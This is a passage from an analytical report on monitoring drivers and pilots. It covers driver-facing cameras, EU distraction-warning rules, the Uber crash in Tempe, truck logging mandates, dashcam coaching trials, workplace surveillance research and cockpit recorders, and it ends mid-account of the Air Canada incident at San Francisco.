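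Drivers also adapt to monitoring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot relied only on a torque sensor to monitor drivers. A driver who learns that nudging the steering wheel silences the warning can do it without looking up, so a test with newcomers may overstate how well such a sensor works once drivers are used to it.

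A camera does not guarantee that a car will notice an inattentive driver. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that engineers tested 14 systems from nine manufacturers and rated 11 of them poor. The engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. Ford's systems alerted the driver at once when the lens or face was covered, but did not detect that the driver was holding a foam block the size of a phone. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face. When a test driver deliberately looked away and held the block in both hands, Lexus's best system gave audible and flashing alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven other systems had not given both alerts after 15 seconds.

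David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. This complicates the claim that the camera is necessary, because part of the danger it is meant to reduce comes from the automation itself. A driver who objects to the camera could drive without the automation. But people also get distracted when they drive manually, and cars in the United States usually don't use their driver-facing cameras to monitor attention then.

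### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before. Uber had designed it to then hold off braking for one second because of concerns about false alarms. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so the main safeguard left was the operator in the driver's seat.

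The NTSB used footage from a camera filming the operator to work out where she had looked. She spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her last look began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash.

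Uber had the footage, but supervisors said they seldom reviewed it. The company told investigators that its spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of this operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, the reviews that did take place identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone ban. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

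Supervisors could have checked more thoroughly without watching all the footage. Ten moments chosen at random from this operator's final trip would, on average, have shown her looking down in three or four, which would have given them good reason to look further. Regular reviews can change an operator's habits, but because they take place after the trip, they can't interrupt a dangerous look at a phone. Response, one of the factors in the formula for psychiatric wards, was missing here, so the operators gave up their privacy in the cab and gained very little safety.

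After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Uber described the system as a coaching tool, and employers of truck drivers use cab video in a similar way.

### The European rule

A car can warn a drowsy or distracted driver without sharing data about the driver, and European law requires this separation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have drowsiness and distraction warnings, whether or not they are partly automated. These systems may continuously record and keep only the data they need to work, inside a "closed-loop system". The data must not be "accessible or made available to third parties at any time", and the system must delete them immediately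 after processing.

The drowsiness warning can work without a camera. The European Commission says it assesses alertness by analysing the vehicle's systems, which can include how the driver steers. The Commission's technical rules forbid it from using biometric information, including facial recognition, in normal operation.

The European Commission allows distraction warning systems to use cameras but forbids them to identify anyone in the vehicle. The detailed requirements apply when the driver looks at an area mostly more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap or the centre console. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit.

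The European Union also requires event data recorders in cars and vans, which store technical data from around the time of a crash. The requirements took effect in stages:

| System | New types of vehicle | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Event data recorder (cars and vans) | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |

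The distraction rule is spreading beyond Europe. The UN forum for vehicle regulations has adopted a regulation based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to fit good monitoring. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars out of five stars, named driver monitoring a primary safety feature in a 2017 plan cited by Mulder and Vellinga. Its 2026 protocols award points for it.

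### Does deletion make the warnings worse?

The limits on recording should not weaken the immediate warning, because the system only has to measure how long the driver has been looking away from the road. Sending the video elsewhere for analysis would delay the warning.

A car that met the European standard would probably have warned the Tempe operator 3.5 seconds into her last look down, about 2.5 seconds before the impact. By the NTSB's figures for speed and braking, the car was then about 48 metres from the woman and needed about 22 metres to stop. The operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, see the woman and brake hard. By the NTSB's more cautious estimate of the latest moment to brake, she would have had only half a second. A warning during her 26.5-second look earlier in the trip might have helped more, if it had persuaded her to put the phone away.

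Most of her other looks were too short to trigger the required warning. Of the 23 in the last three minutes, 16 lasted less than three seconds. The rule's threshold causes this gap, which has nothing to do with privacy. Manufacturers may add stricter warnings, such as one after several short looks within a minute. The car would then need to store the times of recent looks, but not pictures.

A driver can also ignore a warning or switch it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. Because the system can't report the driver to an employer or insurer, any consequence has to come from the car. If the driver doesn't respond, IIHS wants partial automation to slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help, and stay unavailable for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system did all of this in the 2024 tests. The call for help has to send data out of the car, but this can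 be just a location and a request for assistance, without video of the driver.

### Testing the warnings before sale

To approve a distraction warning, testers have at least one driver look at up to 14 parts of the car, including both knees, the glove box and the gear shifter. The driver does this once at low speed and once at higher speed. If the system misses a look, testers can repeat that look twice, and the car fails only if the system misses all three attempts.

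This is a lenient test of sensitivity. Suppose a system misses one long look in five at random. The chance that it misses three in a row is 0.8%, so it would pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. The repeats are meant to filter out the test driver's mistakes. The test is better at finding a place that the camera can never cover. But by default the test driver has no glasses, hat, beard or moustache, and false alarms in normal driving do not affect the pass mark.

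Manufacturers therefore have to supply better evidence, by documenting repeated tests with human drivers and showing that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. These tests require detailed recordings of the drivers, so the deletion rule shifts the loss of privacy from customers to test participants, much as the Japanese fall detector depended on filming a few residents. Test participants are more useful here than in research on falls, because anyone can safely look at a glove box on request. Testers can easily collect the 300 or so trials needed to confirm a miss rate of no more than 1% for such glances, but real drowsiness is much harder to act out.

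The manufacturer loses a record of what goes wrong in customers' cars. If the system keeps mistaking certain glasses for closed eyes, drivers who wear them may switch it off. The manufacturer would have to learn of this from complaints or further tests with volunteers.

### What crash investigators lose

Deletion hinders investigators more, because the event data recorder is not required to store where the driver was looking. It stores the car's speed, braking, tilt and the state of its safety systems shortly before, during and after a collision. It may not store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

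In Tempe, investigators would have had useful evidence without the camera. Records from a streaming service showed that the operator's account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. These records would have made distraction very likely, but only the video showed that she was looking down in the seconds before the crash. Her phone was out of the camera's view, so investigators needed the streaming records to explain what she was looking at.

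Recorders could store the time of each distraction warning given shortly before a crash. Knowing that the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact would help investigators without showing them the inside of the car. However, it would not help if the monitor failed to detect the driver looking away, because the record would be the same as for an attentive driver. Airline investigators can use cockpit recorders, but those record professionals at work, while a car's camera may film a family on holiday.

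Investigators have different needs when software is responsible for the driving. Chapman (2023), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends keeping safety data from low-speed automated vehicles for seven years. The report also recommends that operators blur faces and number plates as soon as the vehicle collects the images, where possible. Regulators would use the safety data to judge the vehicle's behaviour over time, which isn't necessary for a system that only warns a driver.

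### Data that leave the car

A manufacturer that uploads cabin video can use it to find and correct its system's mistakes. But the video also shows passengers, children and phone screens, and drivers then depend on the company's promises about who will see it.

Function creep has already harmed drivers, even with data far less revealing than video. The Drive's *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe* cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that manufacturers including General Motors and Honda had shared customers' "driving scores" with data brokers. Some brokers sold the scores to insurers, which used them to raise customers' premiums. Insurers would probably be even more interested in a score for how often someone looks away from the road, and blurring the driver's face would not prevent its sale.

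The European rule prevents that for data from the two warning systems, but as worded, it does not cover every camera in the cabin. A manufacturer that installs another camera for video calls would have to follow the GDPR, but not the requirement to delete the data immediately. Mulder and Vellinga argue that users should be told whether a car collects data out of necessity or for convenience, which would at least let them tell the two apart.

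Many drivers seem willing to accept monitoring in principle. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which most drivers were comfortable with all three methods they were asked about, including steering-wheel sensors and a camera. But drivers who accept a camera that sounds a chime may not have agreed to let the manufacturer keep the video.

### Cars that detect drunk drivers

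Monitoring for alcohol and drugs has higher stakes, because it may prevent a person from driving. The European Union requires only that new vehicles make it easy to install an alcohol interlock, a device that prevents the engine from starting if the driver fails a breath test. The United States Congress went further in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, directing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology that passively detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. Passive detection requires no action from the driver, such as blowing into a tube. Manufacturers might use cameras that watch the driver's eyes, or sensors that measure alcohol in the air or through the skin.

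NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. After the distraction warning became mandatory in Europe, The Drive described the United States as not far behind in requiring cameras in cars.

Supporters emphasise the lives at stake. The act cites an IIHS estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. To achieve that, it would have to be in nearly every car and stop nearly every drunk driver. Supporters also point out that a passive system would protect people from drivers who would never choose to install an interlock. Privacy critics object that the act does not limit who may keep or receive the readings, which could interest police and insurers. Some opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that it will strand sober people.

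That fear is reasonable if false alarms are even slightly common. Suppose impaired drivers make 5,000 out of a million trips, and a system detects 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would block 4,750 trips by impaired drivers and 9,950 by sober ones, so about two in three blocked trips would be mistakes. For nine in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,900 sober trips. Many more errors would be acceptable in a system that only warned the driver, but a drunk driver could ignore the warning.

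A closed loop like the European one would answer the objection about who receives the readings. It would not prevent wrongful refusals, and deleting the readings immediately would destroy the evidence a sober driver needs to dispute one. The car could instead keep the reading for a few days in a form that only the driver can release.

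## Truck drivers and other workers watched by employers

A car that immediately deletes its data on distraction can warn the driver but can't report the driver to an employer. In trucking, employers often receive data on their drivers, which can include working hours, speed, braking and video from the cab. The usual justification is safety. Whether this monitoring makes the roads safer depends on how drivers respond to being watched, and on whether a warning in the cab would have worked as well.

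### The electronic logging mandate

The United States limits truck drivers' working hours to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could falsify. Since 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation has required nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is harder to manipulate. In 2015 the department estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

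Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the mandate's effects using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers (trucking companies) that had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. They compared these with smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited until the law required the devices.

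The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on drivers' hours after the mandate. But they also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen.

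The three researchers had earlier published raw counts by size of carrier in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, comparing roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018:

| Carrier | Change in unsafe driving violations | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not significant |

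The published figure of 26% is well below the 43.4% in the raw counts, probably because the researchers adjusted for changes such as the growth in freight. Crash counts need similar adjustment, because if small carriers drove more miles in 2018, they would have had more crashes even with no change in the risk per mile. The researchers allowed for this with an index of freight spending and with registration data, but neither measures miles directly. Eight large companies are also an imperfect comparison for thousands of people who own one truck. The study therefore provides strong evidence that compliance improved but weak evidence that crashes increased. It does cast doubt on the large safety benefit that the department had promised.

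Some critics told Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that crashes related to fatigue would be a better measure. Those crashes would better measure whether the device keeps tired drivers off the road, but total crashes are the right measure of the mandate as a whole, because a rule that prevents one crash by a tired driver and causes another by a hurried one hasn't made anyone safer. The data end only five months after strict enforcement began, and drivers may have adjusted their schedules later. According to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, the US government can't confirm that the mandate has improved safety.

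### How time pressure can cancel the gain

The University of Arkansas summary calls this change "offense displacement", meaning that drivers commit fewer of the offences the device records and more of those it doesn't. The researchers suggest a financial reason. Most drivers at these carriers are paid by how much they haul, so a driver who used to exceed the limit on driving hours loses income by obeying it, and can make up some of the loss by driving faster.

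Suppose a driver used to take 12 hours to drive 660 miles, averaging 55 mph, but wrote down 11. With an electronic log that allows only 11 hours, the driver has to average 60 mph or deliver late. The log makes it harder to drive while tired, but it also gives the driver a reason to hurry on every trip of that length.

A small increase in hurried driving can outweigh a large reduction in tired driving. Let *f* be the share of crashes that fatigue causes, *a* the share of those that the device prevents, and *b* the rise in all other crashes. The total number of crashes is then multiplied by

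f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × (1 + b),

and the benefit disappears when b = f × a / (1 − f). If fatigue causes 10% of crashes and the device prevents 40% of those, a rise of 4.4% in other crashes cancels the gain. If fatigue causes 20%, it takes a rise of 10%. University of Arkansas notes that research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes and a much stronger one for unsafe driving, which makes a net loss plausible.

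One possible response is to monitor speed and following distance as well. This might work, but it makes a gap in one kind of monitoring a reason to add another. The other response is to reduce the pressure on drivers. In their trade article, Scott and his colleagues propose more flexible rules on hours, noting that small carriers often have to wait while a customer loads the truck, whereas large ones can leave an empty trailer and collect a full one. Karen Levy, who wrote a book about the devices, gave a similar account in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*. Many drivers told her that the industry's real problems were waiting time and low pay. Paying drivers for the time they wait would require a record of when the truck arrived and left, but not of how the driver behaved in between.

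### Warning lights with and without coaching

Inspectors and employers can see the logging device's data, so the study of the mandate can't show whether drivers would respond as well to information that only they receive. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, came closer to testing this. Between 2012 and 2014, they followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two American companies. One used pickup trucks to service oil and gas wells, and the other delivered refrigerated goods to convenience stores.

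Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. When a sensor registered hard braking, swerving or another sudden movement, the system saved 30 seconds of video and sound. A small light near the mirror stayed green during normal driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors received no summary of these warnings.

The researchers divided the sites into three groups. In the first, drivers had only the light, then the light plus coaching, in which a supervisor privately reviewed video of their risky driving with them. The second group had the same two stages in reverse order, and the control group had neither the light nor coaching. The main outcome was how often drivers did something seriously risky, such as texting or running a stop sign, in a sample of videos triggered by the sensor. The sample included one randomly chosen video per vehicle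 per day. Reviewers at the company that supplied the system scored the videos, and 59,718 were clear enough to use.

| Period | Videos with seriously risky driving | Videos with a seat belt off |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback groups, before | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Light only (as first feedback) | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Light and coaching | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Feedback groups, after it ended | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Control group, before | 12.6% | 31.2% |
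| Control group, during | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Control group, after | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Bell and colleagues compared the odds of risky driving, which are the number of videos that show it divided by the number that don't. With the light and coaching, the odds fell 48% further than in the control group, with a margin of error from 18% to 67%. With the light alone, they fell 14% further, but the margin of error ran from a 49% fall to a 43% rise, so the light may have had no effect. The odds fell 39% further with the light and coaching than with the light alone.

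These estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for repeated recordings of the same vehicle. The advantage of coaching over the control group is only about 28% when calculated directly from the published counts. Coaching still did better than the light, but the headline figure makes the exact size of its advantage look more certain than it is.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sending data out of the cab, so it can't confirm the claim by some employers that drivers won't change without it. A supervisor with the video could tell a driver to put on a seat belt or put down a phone, but the light reacted only to sudden movements. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the light might have done better if they had counted only harsh manoeuvres. Even the drivers who had only the light weren't driving in private, because the video left the vehicle in all three groups and supervisors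 could request any of it, although they had agreed not to look at it outside the coaching periods.

Coaching may also have worked partly as a threat. The researchers didn't know whether the companies rewarded or punished anyone for what the videos showed. To find out whether it matters that supervisors see the videos, they would need to give one group of drivers a camera that detects phones and unfastened belts and alerts only the driver, and give another group the same camera plus coaching. A third group could review their own clips without a supervisor.

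In the final period, after the light and the coaching stopped, risky driving stayed low and was still significantly lower than in the control group. An employer might therefore get much of the benefit from a few months of coaching instead of permanent review. But the cameras were still recording, which may be why the drivers stayed careful, and seat-belt use was no longer significantly higher than in the control group.

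The study has other weaknesses. At the delivery company, the researchers did not assign sites to groups at random. About 16% of the sampled videos had an obstructed view, which would bias the results if riskier drivers blocked the camera more often. The study measured behaviour, not injuries, and the researchers left out collisions, which the supplier did not score because of concerns about liability. NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute that employed several of the researchers, still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash.

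### Earlier trials

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American trucking, describes a trial by Hickman and Hanowski of Virginia Tech in its brief *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System*. For four weeks, cameras recorded drivers without giving them feedback. The researchers then added a warning light and coaching for 13 weeks. Recorded safety events fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, or 38%, among the 36 long-haul drivers who completed the trial, and from 4.0 to 1.9, or 52%, among 41 short-haul drivers at another company.

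Severe events did not fall significantly at either company, and the trial had no control group. The main results also seem to have been reported as significant on the basis of a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. Under the more common two-sided test, neither reduction would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The light and the coaching began together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

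In a later pilot with pickup trucks at an oil and gas company, a supplier fitted monitoring devices without telling the drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020). Once their employer revealed the system and coached them, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. *Evaluation of an In-vehicle Monitoring System*, Virginia Tech's report on the pilot, puts the number of trucks at 21. The secrecy gave the researchers a record of how people drive when they think nobody is watching, which the other trials lacked. But secret monitoring is what workers most object to, and the researchers still couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the coaching and how much from learning about the device.

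### Alarms for tired drivers

Warnings that stay in the cab seem to work much better against drowsiness. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a study at an Australian trucking company in which cameras tracked drivers' eyelids. In the first phase, the system only recorded signs of fatigue. In the second, it sounded an alarm and vibrated the seat. In the third, staff at the supplier's monitoring centre also alerted the company, which could advise the driver to take a break or send a replacement.

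The alarm alone reduced fatigue events per hour driven by 66%, and adding the call to the company brought the reduction to 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came without involving the employer, but the call removed about five in six of the remaining events.

The difference from the warning light in Bell and colleagues' study makes sense because drivers are poor at predicting when they will fall asleep, so they may learn something from an alarm. Drivers who are speeding or not wearing a seat belt usually know it already. A tired driver with a deadline may also need the employer's agreement to stop, which is a practical reason to tell the employer.

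For that purpose the employer needs to know only which driver is tired and when. The supplier received the video, and a reviewer there watched a three-second clip to reject false alarms. This happened even in the phases when the employer received nothing, so again someone was watching the drivers who had only the alarm. The study had no control group and counted fatigue events instead of crashes. The company also had an unusually strong safety programme, and its other measures may have contributed to the result. The 94% may be too optimistic for an employer that would just tell a tired driver to keep going.

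### Suppliers' figures for AI dashcams

Software in newer dashcams can recognise behaviour such as phone use even if the truck doesn't brake or swerve. The largest reported safety gains come from companies that sell these cameras. Samsara, one of the largest sellers, reported that crashes fell by 73% over 30 months in fleets that used its road-facing and driver-facing cameras with alerts and coaching, according to Trucknews' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*. That was more than twice the reduction in fleets with only road-facing cameras. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* gives a 37% fall for all of Samsara's fleets with at least 175 vehicles.

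For privacy, the relevant comparison is with companies that use only road-facing cameras, but Samsara's customers chose which cameras to buy. Companies that also film their drivers may employ more safety staff, fit more automatic brakes or dismiss more people, which could also reduce crashes. If they bought the cameras after an unusually bad year, crashes would probably have fallen somewhat even without them.

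Samsara also reported that harsh events fell by 49% in the first six months, but a fall in recorded events may partly reflect drivers learning what the system records. The supplier in Bell and colleagues' study found that drivers learned to "drive softer" to avoid triggering the camera and could go on using their phones, so it regularly adjusted its triggers.

In a 2023 track test by Virginia Tech, however, a dashcam from Motive gave alerts for 86% of unsafe behaviours, compared with 32% for one from Lytx and 21% for one from Samsara, according to Bulk Transporter's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study*. Motive paid for the test. These figures don't measure how many crashes a camera prevents or how often it gives a careful driver a false alert. If Samsara's cameras performed about as well on the road as in the test, its customers' 73% reduction must have come largely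 from something other than accurate alerts in the cab.

More independent figures may come from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), although it is the research arm of an industry group, the American Trucking Associations. In its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026), ATRI asks carriers for their crashes, violations and miles driven in a year before they had driver-facing cameras and in a year when at least 98% of their trucks had them. It also asks whether they record continuously or only around events, use the footage for coaching or discipline, and let drivers turn on a privacy mode when off duty. A second survey covers carriers without the cameras. The answers could show whether the more private arrangements have worse safety records, which the suppliers' figures don't. But participation is voluntary, and carriers with disappointing results have less reason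 to respond.

### What monitoring does to performance and stress

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring in other jobs for decades, with less encouraging results. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 groups of participants from 63 studies. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 groups, many of them probably the same. A psychology journal published a later version as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023). Both teams reported correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margins of error are in brackets.

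| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | – |

Monitored workers are somewhat more stressed, and there is no clear sign that they perform better. The correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Some workers may suffer much more than the average.

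Counterproductive behaviour, which means breaking an employer's rules or working against its interests, for example by wasting time or mistreating colleagues, was slightly more common among monitored workers. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people may retaliate against an employer who signals distrust. Small carriers' drivers may have reacted this way after the logging mandate, although time pressure explains their behaviour at least as well. But only one of the studies of such behaviour took place in a laboratory, so some of the correlation may exist because employers monitor more closely where they already have trouble.

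Safety monitoring may work even though monitoring in general doesn't improve performance. Performance in these studies often meant entering data quickly or getting good ratings in a call centre. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Safety and performance can also conflict, as when a driver speeds to deliver an hour early.

Siegel and colleagues also excluded studies that monitored whether hospital staff cleaned their hands, because hand-cleaning is a single, well-defined behaviour. That makes sense for a study of work in general, but it removes some of the research most relevant to seat-belt alarms. Monitoring probably changes one simple action more easily than it improves someone's performance across a whole job.

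Ravid and colleagues did find that monitoring was correlated with better performance (0.16) when its purpose was administrative or related to safety. When the employer gave no purpose, the correlation was −0.07 and not significant. The administrative and safety category includes police body cameras and video for analysing how people do a job, and the outcome measured was again performance, not injuries. The results offer some support for telling workers why they are being monitored, but very little for any particular safety camera.

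### What makes monitoring acceptable to workers

Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. They rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive, followed by monitoring of the body and location, and then of work tasks. Monitoring is also more invasive if it tracks individuals instead of groups, and if workers can't influence when it happens. By these criteria, a camera that watches a driver's eyes is very invasive, but an employer can make it less so by limiting when it records and who sees the result.

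How employers use monitoring matters as much as which sensor they choose. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary, reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish workers or when it is continuous or unpredictable. Coaching may also cause stress. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Much of the research in real workplaces comes from call centres, where workers may experience feedback mainly as pressure to go faster, so the effect could differ for a driver told that a tyre nearly left the road.

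Levy says truck drivers find it hard to accept the suggestion that nobody trusts them to tell the truth. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* reports that the reasons carriers gave ATRI in 2023 for not using driver-facing cameras included privacy, confusion over who could see the video, and concern that it would exaggerate drivers' negligence. Truck Driver News' *Driver facing cameras are focus of new ATRI research* says the institute also identified company policies that made drivers more willing to accept the cameras.

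A driver may even want a recording, as a defence after a crash. Since 2024, carriers have been able to send the federal regulator video to have crashes they couldn't have prevented removed from their safety scores. A camera facing the road might prove that another vehicle swerved into the truck, but only one facing the driver can show that the driver was looking ahead. Deleting all video would protect drivers from their employer but leave them without this defence. Saving video only from around the time of a crash, and giving the driver a copy, would preserve most of that defence.

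Monitoring workers while they are off duty is harder to justify. At the oil and gas company in Bell and colleagues' study, workers could use their pickups for personal trips, and the researchers couldn't separate those from work trips. A long-haul driver may sleep in the cab, and switching off the inward-facing camera while the truck is parked would barely reduce road safety.

### From safety to discipline and pay

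The behaviours that reviewers coded in that study show how easily a safety system collects other information. Besides speeding and drowsiness, they included smoking, grooming, eating, rude gestures and raised voices, the last two classed as "unprofessional conduct". The system needed pictures of the driver to detect phones and seat belts, and those pictures also showed other behaviour. Learned obfuscation, the method tested on warehouse images, could hide some of this. Phone use would have to stay visible, however, and an employer could still dismiss someone for it.

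Safety rules can also require equipment that employers then use for other monitoring. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that trucking companies built much broader surveillance on top of the logging mandate. Once a company has to buy a connected device for every cab, tracking more than hours costs little extra.

*Bossware Comes To California*, a report by research and labour organisations, draws on the experience of 25 workers and discusses "surveillance wages", where employers use data to predict the lowest pay a worker would accept. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, quotes a director of one of these organisations, who says some workers lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) cites a union's account of a warehouse where a productivity monitor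 gave some employees panic attacks before they entered the building. Such accounts show that these things happen but not how often.

Discipline also affects the safety data, because a driver who could lose a bonus or a job over a recorded near miss has a reason to block the camera, avoid its triggers or dispute what it shows. Yet an employer that discovers a driver repeatedly texting at 65 mph can't ignore it. Uber dismissed nine of its test-car operators for using their phones, and few people would want it to have used that information only for training. A more workable limit is for employers to state in advance which dangerous acts can lead to discipline, and to use recordings of anything else only for coaching.

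### Limits in law

Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Act's introductory text, fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect tiredness in drivers or pilots. Software that labels a driver angry is banned unless the exception applies. An employer might argue that such software serves safety because angry people drive worse. That argument would be stronger with evidence that the software recognises anger reliably and that acting on its output prevents crashes.

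California passed four laws on AI at work in 2026. As Lansing describes them, AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to track, recognise or predict workers' emotional states and from collecting their neural data. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. SB 951 concerns information about layoffs caused by AI. SB 947 prevents employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss people without human oversight or corroboration.

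In July 2026, the Australian state of Victoria proposed a ban on using biometrics to read workers' emotions, according to Information Age. It also proposed letting employers collect biometric data only if no less intrusive alternative is available. In a truck, this second rule would raise the question of whether an employer needs to receive eye-tracking data when an alarm in the cab already prevents two thirds of fatigue events. The employer could argue that phoning the driver reduces fatigue events further, and the driver could answer that a text message with the word "tired" would be enough to prompt the call.

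SB 947 could reduce drivers' privacy. If a dashcam wrongly reports that a driver was holding a phone, a supervisor who checks the clip can prevent an unfair dismissal. But the supervisor has to see inside the cab to do this, and the company has to keep the clip until any appeal is over.

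## Recorders in aircraft cockpits

Airline pilots also work in front of a recorder, which picks up everything they say. Unlike the companies that discipline truck drivers over video, the people who hold a cockpit recording face legal limits on how they may use it. Aviation protects pilots' privacy mainly through these limits rather than by recording less. Many pilots do not trust the limits enough to accept cameras, which American investigators have wanted in airliners since 2000.

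### What the recorders capture

An airliner carries two kinds of crash-resistant recorder. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, engine power and the positions of the controls. American airliners built since 2002 record at least 88 such measurements and keep the last 25 hours of data. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls and cockpit sounds, usually through a microphone above and between the pilots.

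According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), engine noise, stall warnings and clicks help investigators work out how fast the engines were turning and when a system failed. The pilots' speech helps show whether they followed procedures, and whether they were distracted, tired or overworked. Disguising the voices would not protect the pilots' privacy, because the airline knows who was flying.

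A voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and, once its memory is full, records over the oldest sound. The first ones, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and American rules later required two hours. Overwriting protects privacy as a side effect, since a remark made early in a long flight is gone before landing. A serious crash cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the last two hours. After a lesser incident the power stays on, and the recorder keeps erasing unless someone switches it off.

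### The lost recording from San Francisco

In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner that had clearance to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. Four other airliners were on the taxiway. The crew descended to 100 feet and passed over one aircraft, then another, before starting to climb away.

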